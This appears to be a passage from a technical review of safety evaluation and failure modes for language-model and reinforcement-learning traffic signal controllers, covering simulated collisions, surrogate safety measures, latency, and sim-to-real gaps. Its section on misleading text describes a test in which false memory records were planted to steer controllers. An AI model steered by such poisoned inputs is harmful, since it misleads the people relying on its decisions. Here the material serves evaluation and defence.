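These settings may explain why researchers disagree about whether SUMO produces collisions. Al Rafi and colleagues describe its traffic as "collision-free by construction" and give collisions no weight in their score. *Slower but Faster* (2026), which compares signals with self-organised traffic, reports 36.6 collisions per run for actuated control during the largest surge in demand. AcoLight, another signal controller in the study, never averaged more than 0.3. A gap that large is worth investigating, but researchers cannot convert these counts into crashes per year on a real street.

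### Near-misses as a substitute for crashes

Because crashes are rare, researchers often count near-misses. These counts are called surrogate safety measures, and the two best known use time-to-collision and post-encroachment time.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and course. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. Suppose the light turns yellow, the first driver brakes, and the second expects to go through. When the first car has slowed to 6 m/s and the second is 10 metres behind at 14 m/s, the TTC is 10/(14 − 6) = 1.25 seconds. Al Rafi and colleagues would count this as a conflict because the TTC is below their threshold of 1.5 seconds.

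Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and another arriving there. At the example junction in the section on safe changes, the last southbound car clears the crossing point 2.5 seconds after its yellow ends, and an eastbound car already at full speed reaches that point 0.5 seconds after its own green begins. With a 3-second all-red, the eastbound car arrives at 3.5 seconds and the PET is 1 second. With the same signal timing, if the eastbound driver starts from rest and takes 4.1 seconds, the typical time that McGee and colleagues found, the PET is 4.6 seconds.

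Both measures therefore depend heavily on how the simulated drivers behave. Under Krauß's condition, with the same headway and braking rate as before, a car at 14 m/s behind one at 6 m/s must have a gap of at least 32 metres. At that gap, its TTC would be about 4 seconds, not 1.25. Lower values can still occur briefly when the leader brakes hard between two updates of the follower's speed. The simulator's time step causes these lower values, while a real near-miss often happens because a driver was looking at something else.

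Time-to-collision (TTC) also misses some danger. A car 3 metres behind another at the same speed has no TTC because the gap is not closing, but it would hit the car in front if that car braked suddenly. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* proposes a measure for such cases.

The choice of conflict types matters just as much. Al Rafi and colleagues count only rear-end conflicts, which they consider the type that signal control causes. This is reasonable for comparing how often controllers force drivers to brake, but an all-red interval that is two seconds too short mainly endangers cars on crossing paths, and the count could miss that danger entirely. Karbasi, Yang and Razavi (2024) separate simulated conflicts by type in their study of an RL signal controller, which makes it easier to notice when one kind of conflict replaces another.

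A simulated conflict count can predict crashes only if simulated near-misses predict real near-misses and real near-misses predict crashes. A good validation study would count conflicts at many signalised junctions and compare the counts with several years of crash records. It would also check whether the counts predict crashes better than traffic volume does, since busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes. Al Rafi and colleagues take their measure and threshold from a review of surrogate measures, which makes the choice conventional but does not validate it for SUMO's simulated drivers.

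*Slower but Faster* offers a weaker check on whether simulated scores measure safety. In its simulations, converting a substantial share of the network away from signals nearly eliminated safety-critical events, and before-and-after studies of real conversions also suggest that they improve safety. This is some evidence that the simulator can rank very different kinds of junction by safety, but much weaker evidence that it can rank two signal controllers that differ only in which phase they choose next.

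### Ambulances and slow pedestrians

Some papers on language-model controllers present faster service for vulnerable or urgent road users as a safety result. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for "safety-critical" traffic that works from images of a simulated junction. A language model chooses between a fast reinforcement-learning (RL) controller for routine traffic and a slower branch, where several language-model agents assess the phases, give priority to emergency vehicles and check the rules. Emergency vehicles waited up to 65% less than under RL alone, while performance in ordinary traffic fell by less than 1%.

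The 65% figure is the best case and measures delay for only one class of vehicle. That delay matters, but the score improves even if the signal lets an ambulance through sooner by changing in a way that forces other drivers to brake hard.

Wei and colleagues report two such scores for their virtual traffic police, in which a language model adjusts the parameters of a conventional controller. When that controller is max pressure, it multiplies each movement's pressure by a weight the model sets. In the earlier example, the pressure was 3 for east–west and 6 for north–south. If an ambulance approaches from the west and the model raises the east–west weights from 1 to 3, the east–west pressure becomes 9 and the east–west phase goes next.

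The model receives a description of the incident and examples of similar ones from a small database. A second language-model call checks whether the first picked the right lanes, correctly identified how their capacity had changed, and adjusted the weights by a suitable amount. The system stores this assessment in the database for use in later incidents.

The test used one isolated junction in SUMO for a simulated hour. The database started with six examples, all about crashes or roadworks, so ambulances and slow pedestrians were new to the system. Ten ambulances arrived at regular intervals. The researchers also tried model predictive control (MPC), which chooses timings by forecasting queues a short way ahead. These are the average ambulance delays in seconds:

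| System | Max pressure, oversaturated | Max pressure, moderate | MPC, oversaturated | MPC, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 97.6 | 9.1 | 50.4 | 12.4 |
| Basic prompt, DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1 | 12.5 | 65.7 | 7.8 |
| Basic prompt, GPT-4o | 71.5 | 11.1 | 47.1 | 12.8 |
| Full system, first encounter, DeepSeek-V3 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Full system, first encounter, GPT-4o | 71.0 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 6.3 |
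| Full system, second encounter, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Full system, second encounter, GPT-4o | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The full system reduced the delay in every case, but by very different amounts. In oversaturated traffic with max pressure, the delay on first encounter fell from 97.6 seconds to 5.2 with DeepSeek-V3 but only to 71.0 with GPT-4o. The first encounter is the relevant one for an incident that nobody foresaw, because the second repeats the same incident after the system has stored feedback on it. With the basic prompt, which contained only the task and the incident, the language model increased the delay in four of the eight cases.

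The pedestrian score is the share of elderly people who finish crossing during the green. They walked at 0.7 m/s, so they covered only 21 metres in the 30-second minimum green, which was meant for people walking at 1.3 m/s. Under max pressure alone, 29.7% finished in time. On first encounter, the full system raised this to 84.5% with DeepSeek-V3 and 98.0% with GPT-4o. With MPC, the shares were 39.9% and 86.5%, respectively. GPT-4o had done worse for ambulances, so neither model was more reliable overall. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

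With max pressure, the basic prompt again did harm, cutting the share of pedestrians who finished in time from 29.7% to 4.1% with DeepSeek-V3 and to 16.2% with GPT-4o. Nearly all the published percentages fit a total of 148 pedestrians, which would mean that the number who finished in time fell from 44 to 6 with DeepSeek-V3.

The completion rate measures safety more directly than ambulance delay does, because someone still on the crossing when the light changes may meet moving traffic. But it counts a person one step from the kerb the same as one in the middle of the road, and it does not record whether a car came near either of them. The study also leaves out conventional controllers designed to handle these cases. Many real signals can use a fixed rule to give an approaching emergency vehicle a green light, and a detector could extend the crossing time for a slow walker. The study shows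 that a language model can improve on a controller with neither function, but it does not test whether a language model is needed.

### Making simulated drivers crash

A more direct approach is to make the simulated drivers dangerous and count the collisions. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022) did this for RL controllers in SUMO by raising the probability that drivers ignore conflicting vehicles already in the junction. It focused on permitted left turns, in which drivers turn across oncoming traffic when they see a gap. Its safety rules come from FHWA's signal timing manual, including one that forbids permitted left turns when the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic exceeds 45 mph.

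The researchers built these rules into the controller in several ways. One version filters the controller's actions, another adds a penalty to the reward, and a third changes the loss function that training minimises. These are averages over ten runs at a synthetic junction:

| Controller | Average delay (s) | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| RL without safety rules | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Rules in the loss function | 13.07 | 3.8 |
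| Rules as a filter | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| Rules in the reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Fixed time | 27.38 | 7.0 |

Plain RL had the shortest delay but the most collisions, three and a half times as many as fixed-time control. This is strong evidence against treating the usual delay scores as a sign of safety. However, the filtered controller had a shorter delay and fewer collisions than fixed-time control, so safety and speed did not always conflict.

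Du and colleagues expected the filter to prevent every collision. When some still occurred, they replayed them. In one, a left-turning car entered on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the junction when its light turned red, and it collided with an opposing car. The filter's left-turn rules did not cover these situations, which depend on the yellow light and the time allowed for clearing the junction.

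The difference between 0.2 and 0.0 collisions per run is too small to interpret. If collisions occur independently, ten runs without one are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of up to 0.3 per run. The absolute numbers depend on how reckless the researchers made the simulated drivers, and the ranking of controllers holds only for the kind of driver mistake simulated. A controller that protects every left turn does well when drivers ignore oncoming cars, but if that protection requires more phase changes, it might do worse when drivers brake late at yellow.

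Du and colleagues also found that collisions were generally more common when the controller could choose any phase next than when it could only adjust phase lengths in a fixed order. Most language-model controllers can choose any phase next. But the standard LLMLight junctions give left turns their own phase, which avoids the main hazard in this experiment.

In *Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) search for dangerous traffic patterns rather than dangerous drivers. A second RL system varies the travel demand in a simulator to find patterns under which a given controller performs unsafely. The risk score combines the severity of surrogate crashes under each pattern with how often the pattern occurs in more than 11 years of real signal data.

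Frequency matters as well as severity. In a simplified example, a pattern with a severity of 50 that occurs in one hour out of 1,000 adds 0.05 to the expected risk. A pattern with a severity of 2 that occurs in one hour out of ten adds 0.2, so the milder, more common problem deserves attention first. The researchers then retrained weak controllers with more examples of the dangerous patterns. This consistently reduced the expected risk more than retraining that ignored those patterns, with a slight to modest loss of efficiency.

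The method does not depend on how the controller works, so it should apply to language models too. A search of 1,000 one-hour runs would require about 103,000 decisions at one junction. At two seconds each, that is 57 hours of computing, which is feasible. But the search varies only traffic demand, and the severity score relies on simulated drivers. A controller could pass and still be unsafe when a detector fails or a pedestrian steps out late.

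### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

Some faults hardly depend on the driver model. If a controller never serves the side street, requests two conflicting greens, or changes phase 200 times an hour, researchers can see this directly in the record of its signals. Given the same inputs, the controller would do the same on a real street, however carefully people drive. Researchers can find such faults in a simulator within minutes and without putting anyone at risk. They can also send ten ambulances through a junction in an hour, or repeat one awkward arrival a thousand times.

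A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because an unsafe controller can pass too. Suppose half of all candidate controllers are unsafe, and a test fails 60% of the unsafe ones and 2% of the safe ones. A controller that fails then has a 97% chance of being unsafe, while one that passes still has a 29% chance. These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance occurs whenever a test passes many unsafe controllers and fails few safe ones.

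False alarms can also weaken the evidence from a failure. If map errors made 30% of the safe controllers fail, a controller that failed would have only a 67% chance of being unsafe. Jakob advises SUMO users to watch the seconds before a collision on screen. A replay can often show whether the cause was a bad signal change or a misdrawn lane that made two car shapes overlap.

Average travel time can hide a very long wait. If one car waits an hour at a red light while 2,000 others get through normally, the average rises by only 1.8 seconds. Researchers also need to record the longest wait for each movement, which would reveal the problem. When they use this measure in SUMO, they need to check the settings, because the simulator teleports vehicles that have been unable to move for a long time. If it removes the stranded car this way, the queue clears and the controller appears to have served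 it.

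## How language models fail as controllers

Most of the signal controllers covered here choose the next phase themselves. Average travel time measures how well a controller does when its answers arrive and make sense, but on a street, some answers will be unusable, wrong or late, and some will never arrive. Researchers have measured only some of these failures in signal control, so part of the evidence comes from bus control, simulated process plants and a coordination game.

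### Unusable answers and invented facts

A language model writes its answer in pieces, choosing each because it fits the text so far. The result is usually sensible, but it may name a phase that does not exist or use queues that do not match those in the prompt. In a transcript from *OracleTSC*, an untuned model considers two phases that are not on its list, ETL and WTL, mixes up which counts belong to which phase, and goes over the same phase several times. After fine-tuning, the model reasons in a few short steps and ends with one valid phase.

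Fine-tuning also helped HeraldLight, the controller in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, which gave bad outputs in 0.163% of interactions, compared with 9.23% for a plain agent. In HeraldLight, a smaller model runs the simulated signals, software marks the decisions that failed, and a stronger model, the critic, writes a corrected answer for each. The smaller model then trains on both versions, with the corrected one scored higher. In the published algorithm, the simulator carries out each answer before the critic reviews it, so the critic's corrections help train the smaller model but do not stop a bad answer from reaching the signals.

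On the Hangzhou 2 file, adding the critic cut average travel time by less than 2%, from 303.6 to 297.9 seconds. If the error rates compare the same two versions, bad outputs became more than 50 times rarer while travel time, the main measure, hardly changed.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, put a check before the action instead. They simulated two process plants, one that mixes liquids in tanks and one with a cooled chemical reactor, and introduced faults. One language-model call plans a recovery, and a second chooses the pump and valve settings or new targets for the plant's ordinary controllers. A simulation tries out the result, and conventional code accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again, up to a limit. If nothing passes, a conventional safety system takes over. The researchers ran each fault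 ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, both now old:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: degraded pump | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: three other faults | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouling | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

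When the pump in the mixing plant was degraded, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything it should have, but 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. It kept switching on the main pump as well, although the plan it had received already accounted for the fault. When the sensor was faulty, it made a bad plan that avoided equipment that still worked, then followed that plan without error.

Retrying with feedback rescued every run that began with a mistake for the three easier mixing faults, 44% of such runs for the degraded pump, 33% for the faulty sensor and none for the stuck cooling valve. If each retry had had the same 40% chance of success as the first attempt, at least one of the six failed cooling runs would almost certainly have recovered. Feedback can correct a small error, but a model that has misunderstood the situation tends to repeat its mistake. A signal controller that retries invalid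 answers, as ReasonLight does, could have the same problem, so the retry limit and the fallback used after it is reached matter.

Vyas and colleagues point out that their simulation can test an action only against faults that somebody has modelled in advance. At a junction, a plan based on a detector stuck at zero would pass a simulation that assumes the detectors work.

### Different answers to the same traffic

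Language models normally pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Even with that randomness turned off, the output of a model on a provider's shared servers may still vary. *OracleTSC* uses the term "reasoning drift" for explanations that differ so much between attempts that they lead to different phases for the same traffic, a problem that longer reasoning did not eliminate.

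The remedy in OracleTSC is a training reward for agreement. The model answers the same prompt eight times, and a script counts how many answers name each phase. The reward for acting on phase j is based on

p_j = exp(n_j/τ) / Σ exp(n_k/τ),

where n_j is the number of answers that name phase j, the sum runs over all phases, and τ sets how much small differences count. As τ approaches zero, the reward becomes 1 if the chosen phase is the most common answer and 0 if it is not. The model gets this reward only when the queues also shrink by more than a set threshold, because otherwise training would favour answers that are consistent and bad.

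The same threshold, called the hurdle, can also be subtracted from the ordinary reward for shorter queues, so that actions with little effect count against the model. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at one Hangzhou junction:

| Training | Average travel time (s) | Average queue (cars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 594.9 | 138.6 |
| Reward for shorter queues | 391.1 | 117.0 |
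| With agreement reward | 204.0 | 71.1 |
| With hurdle | 174.8 | 56.9 |
| With both | 146.9 | 45.5 |

The agreement reward nearly halved travel time when the researchers added it to the basic reward. It is less clear how much it helped on top of the hurdle, because the last two rows of the table use different hurdle values. The table reports traffic results but not how often the eight answers agreed. The finished controller easily beat max pressure, at 303.8 seconds, but the best reinforcement-learning controller averaged 104.3 seconds.

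*LongBusBench* (Hu and Wang, 2026) measured repeatability more directly, in bus control. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch because a late bus finds more passengers waiting and falls further behind. A controller can counter this by holding some buses at stops. Hu and Wang ran 40 eight-hour simulations with gpt-6-luna, a 2026 model, and later repeated the live calls. They tested two agents that wrote a separate plan for every bus. The average passenger wait was identical in only 9 of the 40 cases for one agent and 4 for the other. It was identical in all 40 for MEMBus, the researchers' own system.

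MEMBus is repeatable because it leaves the model little to decide. Every 15 minutes, the model picks one of seven preset holding programs, after conventional software has already recommended one based on earlier trial runs. Hu and Wang tried seven language models, and all of them followed every correct recommendation, so passengers waited equally long with each. A conventional holding rule, tuned in advance, did about as well, with an average wait of 424 seconds compared with 425 for MEMBus. Limiting the model's choices this way makes a controller predictable, but it weakens the case for using a language model.

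If a language model chooses different phases for the same traffic state, this does little harm when the phases are almost equally good. It matters more for testing, because a controller that passed in one run may choose differently in the next. A useful test would present the same few hundred traffic states many times, then report how often the model's choice differs and how much delay the difference causes.

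### Wording and model updates

How a prompt describes the task can matter as much as the traffic data. In the ReasonLight tests, fuller instructions alone sharply cut emergency vehicles' waits. Hu and Wang found a similar effect with one of their agents. When they prompted it to write a plan for every bus, passengers waited 1,072 seconds on average, about the same as with no holding. The average fell to about 675 seconds when they prompted it to choose among the seven programs instead. That prompt also changed the available actions, so wording alone does not explain the difference.

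Results for the same named model also differ between papers. On Jinan 1, ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 537 seconds in the LLMLight study and 316 in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, although the two papers' fixed-time scores agree to the second decimal place. OpenAI updated ChatGPT-3.5 several times, so the papers may have tested different versions. But Llama 2 also improved on Hangzhou 1, from about 723 seconds to 469, and its published weights do not change. Prompts or settings can evidently change a score by this much without a model update.

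A provider may replace the model behind a name while the city's own software stays the same, and such a silent update is difficult to detect from the outside. Vyas and colleagues replaced one OpenAI model with another and changed nothing else, which gives some idea of the effect. Success with the stuck cooling valve rose from 4 runs in 10 to all 10. With fouling it fell from 9 to 8, a difference that could easily be chance. An update may well be an improvement, but only retesting can show which situations have changed.

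A city can ask for a dated version of the model, as the LLMLight researchers did, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so asking for a dated one only postpones the problem. In either case, engineers should keep a set of recorded traffic states and compare the model's answers to them before and after every change. Hu and Wang archived their requests and replies, which lets others reproduce their runs exactly and provides the earlier answers needed for such a comparison.

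### Late answers and the paused clock

Most simulators, like the one in the LLMLight tests, pause while the model chooses a signal phase. A model that takes an hour to choose gets the same score as one that takes a second if they choose the same phases.

Reported response times for language models at signals range from about one second, the low end of the SignalClaw study's estimate, to about nine seconds. In *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, a graphics card took 9.09 seconds to answer a batch of about three prompts. With the benchmark's usual 30-second green, software would have to send the request by about second 21 to get an answer before the green ended. On a lane that carries 600 cars an hour, one or two more cars would arrive during the wait, which could change the decision only if it was close.

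Capacity may be a bigger problem than delay. HeraldLight can choose greens of up to 40 seconds, each followed by 5 seconds of yellow and all-red. Even if every green lasted the full 40 seconds, the 16 Hangzhou junctions would need 1,280 decisions an hour. At the reported rate, one card would take about 68 minutes to make them. A second card or larger batches would solve this, but the shortfall didn't show up in the simulation because the simulator's clock was paused while the model computed.

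Hu and Wang repeated their main comparison without pausing the simulation while the model worked. The model received the state of the route at the moment of the request, and the old holding program stayed in effect until the first five-minute control point after the answer arrived. The median delay was 48 to 55 seconds, and about one answer in ten took more than two and a half minutes. Passengers under MEMBus waited 437.9 seconds, compared with 424.9 in the main comparison. The 3.05% increase was not statistically significant, and the ranking of the controllers did not change.

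This is encouraging for slow decisions, but it does not carry over directly to signals. A bus program runs for 15 minutes, so losing one minute hardly matters. In the standard signal benchmark, each decision covers 35 seconds, so an answer that took as long as the median bus answer would arrive after the next decision was due. The model's median service time was only 8 to 12 seconds. The rest of the delay included queueing at a gateway shared by many requests, which a faster model would not remove.

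Some methods of correcting a model's wrong answers also delay its answers. In the process plants, each model call took two or three seconds, but a whole run, including simulations, checks and retries, averaged between 33 and 52 seconds. A signal controller that uses a critic, eight sampled answers or several retries would need a deadline for the whole procedure. Researchers could test such a controller in SUMO by letting the current phase continue while the procedure runs, applying each answer after its measured delay, and discarding any answer that misses the deadline.

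### Lost connections

Hu and Wang also ran a shorter test with a decision every 15 seconds, which is closer to the pace of a traffic signal. They compared a version of MEMBus with a controller that had no memory, and each made 2,000 decisions. Each had to fall back 98 times (4.9% of decisions), leaving every bus with the instruction it already had. Across both controllers, 351 of 8,000 calls failed in transport.

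At a junction that makes 103 decisions an hour, the same rate would mean about five missing answers an hour. A more capable model would not help, because the requests or replies got lost on the way. Five isolated losses each cause a delay of a few seconds, but five in a row leave the junction without a new decision for nearly three minutes, so studies should report the longest run of failures as well as the total.

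When gateway errors disrupted some of the eight-hour bus tests, the researchers switched on automatic retries and reran the affected cases. This is reasonable for comparing control methods, and waiting differed little between the two attempts in 15 paired cases per method. But the main results therefore contain no failed calls, and a city could not rerun real traffic after a call failed.

Conventional control is the obvious fallback. The running-clock test gives a rough idea of how little a fallback can harm performance: the previous program continued at 34% of the control points, and results were about 3% worse. Holding the last choice is less suitable at a signal, because one approach would stay red. A local actuated controller could take over after a deadline and serve every approach until the connection returned. Vyas and colleagues count every fallback as a failure of the language model,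 even if the plant keeps running. Signal studies could adopt this rule, because otherwise a good fallback makes an unreliable model look dependable.

### Misleading text and false records

A language model receives task instructions, traffic counts and outside reports all as text. It cannot reliably distinguish trustworthy parts from untrustworthy ones, so a false report or a corrupted record can change its decision. Conventional software that accepts only numbers in fixed fields can also receive false data, but nobody can use those fields to give it new instructions.

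Hu and Wang tested the effect of false records in 48 runs on 16 routes by making the worst holding program look like the best one. When the false records were present from the start, average waiting over the first five hours rose by 39.6% under MEMBus and by 30.6% under a similar agent that kept its old records.

MEMBus compares the queues it observes with those its records predict and stops using records that fit badly. It suspended the false record in 43 of the 48 runs, typically after about two hours, but later restored it in 42. The other agent chose the false program in 99.6% of its decisions. In a second test, the false record appeared only after an hour of normal service. MEMBus then retired it in all 48 runs within about an hour, helped by an older, genuine record that matched the queues.

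The language models were better at detecting a contradiction than a consistent set of false records, which gave them nothing conflicting to compare. When the underlying records were genuine but the recommendation did not fit them, five of the seven models overrode the recommendation in at least 85% of reviews. Signal designers can reduce the danger of false records by checking reports against detector counts and by limiting how far any single report can change the timings.

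### Whether the explanation matches the choice

Researchers often present written reasons as the main advantage of language models over reinforcement learning. A reason helps an engineer find a fault only if it describes what determined the choice. *OracleTSC* explicitly does not guarantee this, and describes its explanations as readable rationales that may differ from the model's internal process. Its training rewards shorter queues and agreement on the final phase. No part of that reward checks whether the explanation matches how the model chose, so clearer explanations after training are only weak evidence that they do.

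Asking for different written reasoning can change the decision. In the ReasonLight tests, emergency vehicles waited less when the prompt prescribed an order of reasoning. Any particular explanation may still be wrong, however. In MEMBus, the recommendation alone predicts the choice whenever that recommendation is correct. A reply that justified the choice by the current gaps between buses could describe those gaps accurately and still omit the deciding factor.

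Engineers can test a model's explanations by changing the facts cited in them. In the LLMLight example, the model's explanation for choosing the north–south left turns was their queue of seven cars. The model should switch to another phase if a tester cuts that queue to one car, but keep its choice if the tester only lists the phases in a different order. Testers need to run each version several times because answers vary even when the prompt doesn't change. The share of explanations that pass would measure interpretability far better than a few well-chosen transcripts.

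Another option is to calculate the signal's action from the model's stated reason. In the virtual traffic police system, a conventional controller calculates the timings from the lane capacity that the language model states. That number therefore determines what the signal does, although it remains unclear why the model chose it. This works less well if the next step is also a language model. In the mixing plant, the second call assessed the degraded pump independently, although the first had already chosen a plan.

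### One model at many junctions

If 20 junctions use the same model on the same server, they can fail together. Suppose each junction gets a bad answer in 1% of its decisions. With independent failures, five or more junctions would fail at the same decision about once in ten months. If the failures come from a shared server that is down 1% of the time, all 20 fail together about once an hour. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. For N junctions with failure probability p, the variance of the number that fail at once is

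Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two junctions. With 20 junctions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 10.5 times as large as with independent failures.

Controllers at neighbouring junctions can also fail when each decision is reasonable on its own. Two of them might both detect space in the road between them and release a long queue into it at the same time. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied this kind of problem with a simple game. Three or four language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource, and only one or two units are available per round. They cannot communicate, but they see how many agents made requests in recent rounds. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%.

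If three agents each requested a single unit at random with a probability of one third, overload would occur in only 25.9% of rounds. Mori and Johnson argue that the language models reason alike from the same history and therefore act alike. Their scoring rule probably also contributes. An agent gains a point by requesting when there is room, or by waiting when too many others request. With three agents and one unit, if two request half the time, the third scores equally well on average by requesting or waiting. If all three request half the time, the resource is overloaded in half the rounds. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8% is close to that, so selfish play could explain much of it without any similarity in reasoning.

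The experiment was very different from traffic control. It had no roads or queues, and many of the agents had instructions to be, for example, optimistic or contrarian. The researchers also did not fully control the comparison between larger and smaller models. Queues differ between real junctions, and a waiting queue grows until it is the obvious one to give a green light. In the standard benchmarks, the same model runs at all 12 Jinan junctions, or all 196 in New York, and still beats max pressure on average travel time. Identical models therefore do not necessarily interfere with each other, at least while everything works.

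The benchmarks do not include a shared outage or a bad update. Cities can limit the damage by updating a few junctions at a time and keeping an offline fallback in each cabinet. Mori and Johnson suggest adding randomness to the agents' actions, but this suits signals poorly because drivers on a main road benefit when successive greens follow a predictable pattern.

### What stronger models fix

Stronger models can now mostly choose a sensible phase. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* reports average travel times from 275 to 1,136 seconds for 11 general models on Jinan 1. The four best, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and ERNIE 4.0, are within two seconds of one another and slightly better than max pressure. The untuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters could not complete the Hangzhou 2 test, even with queue forecasts in its prompt.

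Unusable answers have also become rare, at least for simple choices. In one set of bus experiments by Hu and Wang, gpt-6-luna chose from a menu of holding programs 23,040 times without a recorded failure. Most of the general models in signal tests are older, dating from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-5-mini, in the CuraLight study, is among the newest. A 2026 model would probably make fewer mistakes in reading queues and naming phases, but researchers still need to measure this at signals.

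Better language ability would not restore a lost connection, shorten the queue at a shared gateway or prevent a provider from changing the model. A stronger model might, however, be better at weighing old evidence against new. Hu and Wang tested this ability over seven simulated days on eight bus routes, with demand rising until the routes were overloaded. The software updated its recommendations and eventually advised against holding buses. On the first day, gpt-6-luna followed every recommendation. By the seventh, it followed 23% of them in the full system and 2% in a simpler version, because it kept relying on old trial records that favoured holding.

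Passengers under the full system waited 1,781 seconds on average, compared with 1,568 when a script made the choices and 1,726 with no control. The difference from no control could be chance, but the script did better than the full system on all eight routes. The model's extended reasoning was off, and turning it on might have helped. A signal controller could also fail by continuing to favour a phase that worked well before a lane closed, and a standard one-hour test would be too short to reveal this.

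## How results change when conditions differ from the simulator

A controller developed in a simulator usually performs differently on a street, a change known as the sim-to-real gap. In *The Real Deal*, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) reviewed work on reinforcement-learning (RL) signal control and knew of no such controller that had run on a street, although researchers routinely named deployment as the next step. They listed four obstacles: unreliable detectors, unreliable communication between junctions, compliance with signal rules, and the mix of road users. In September 2026, Al Rafi and colleagues published Sim2Signal, a benchmark that measures how much several differences between simulator and street harm a controller's performance.

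### Where a simulator and a street can differ

Let s be the true state of a junction. The controller receives an observation o = h(s) and requests an action a. The equipment carries out ã = g(a), the traffic moves to a new state with probability T(s′ | s, ã), and a reward R scores the result. Al Rafi and colleagues define one gap for each of the functions h, g, T and R. These are examples from the junction where a main road meets a side street:

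| Gap | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (h) | The data the controller gets | Twelve cars wait on the side street, but the detector reaches back only 30 metres and counts four. |
| Action (g) | The effect of its commands | The model requests the side street, but a countdown holds the main road's green for another 20 seconds. |
| Transition (T) | The way traffic moves | In snow, cars start slowly, and a green that cleared ten of them in the simulator clears six. |
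| Reward (R) | The agency's goals | The controller learned to shorten queues, but the agency also wants fewer near-collisions. |

### A second simulator in place of the street

Sim2Signal trains controllers in CityFlow and tests them in SUMO, which stands in for the real world. Because both are simulators, the researchers can introduce one difference at a time and measure its effect. They built ten road networks, with 1 to 16 signals each, from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. The tests cover 33 settings, 18 remedies and two RL controllers, DQN and PressLight, in 3,760 runs.

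Before introducing any difference, the researchers adjusted the vehicle settings until a trained controller performed about the same in both simulators. Travel times still differed by 0.3 to 19.3 seconds, with a median of 9. These differences were small next to the gaps that followed, but as large as some of the leads in language-model studies. LLMLight's best model, for example, beat max pressure on Jinan 1 by 7.5 seconds. At the single junction in Cologne, the same DQN controller averaged 42 seconds in CityFlow and 55 in SUMO, almost a third longer.

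DQN got worse under every kind of difference. The benchmark's appendix gives the travel time added in each case, including the small calibration difference, and these are the medians and maxima for DQN without a remedy:

| Difference in SUMO | Median added (s) | Maximum added (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands take effect 20–60 seconds late | 466 | 2,053 |
| Detectors cover only 10–100 metres | 322 | 2,373 |
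| Random errors in the readings | 102 | 1,331 |
| Slower or heavier vehicles, rain, snow | 76 | 2,069 |
| 5–70% of detectors dead | 69 | 2,381 |
| US rules on phase changes | 61 | 1,759 |

All six maxima come from the single junction in Bullhead City. When its detectors covered only the last 100 metres before the stop line, traffic locked up and 81 vehicles finished their trips in the hour, compared with about 1,370 normally. At the same junction, PressLight lost 25 seconds under the heaviest sensor noise and 29 seconds in simulated snow, while DQN lost more than 1,100 seconds under the noise and more than 2,000 in the snow. The tests used a single random seed, so these extremes may come from one neural network that generalised badly, which makes the medians safer to rely on.

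### Late commands

The delay tests imitate signals that run a countdown before they change. DQN issues a command every 10 seconds, but each one takes effect 20 to 60 seconds later, so two to six commands are always pending.

Suppose ten cars wait on the main road, which has a green light, and eight wait on the side street. The controller sends a command to extend the main-road green because that queue is longer, but the command takes effect 20 seconds later. If one car leaves every two seconds, the main-road queue has cleared by then, and the extra green keeps the side street waiting when no cars are left to use it.

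One remedy, Delayed-Q, learns to predict how traffic develops. It uses the pending commands to predict the traffic at the time a new command will take effect, then chooses a phase for that traffic. In the example, it would predict an empty main road and pick the side street. Delayed-Q cut DQN's median added travel time from 466 seconds to 60, although it assumed a 20-second delay in every test. A variant that trained with the delay but still chose phases based on the current queues cut the added time only to 350 seconds, so most of the benefit comes from the prediction.

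A fixed-time plan avoids this problem because it does not rely on commands arriving on time. DQN without a remedy for delay was slower than a fixed-time plan with 30-second phases in all 40 combinations of network and delay. The plan was still at least as fast as Delayed-Q in about half of them. A city that cannot shorten such delays might do better with a fixed-time plan than with a more sophisticated controller.

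### Short-sighted and dead detectors

Real detectors cover less road than simulated ones. Al Rafi and colleagues took their test ranges from traffic detector handbooks, where pavement loops cover a few metres to about 35 metres and video detectors reach roughly 60 metres. LLMLight's prompt includes car counts for three segments that together span the whole lane. Many junctions would need new equipment to supply those counts.

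Detectors also fail often. The researchers cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors, in which 25% sent no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. In the benchmark, a failed detector reports zero for the whole hour, as it would if the lane were empty.

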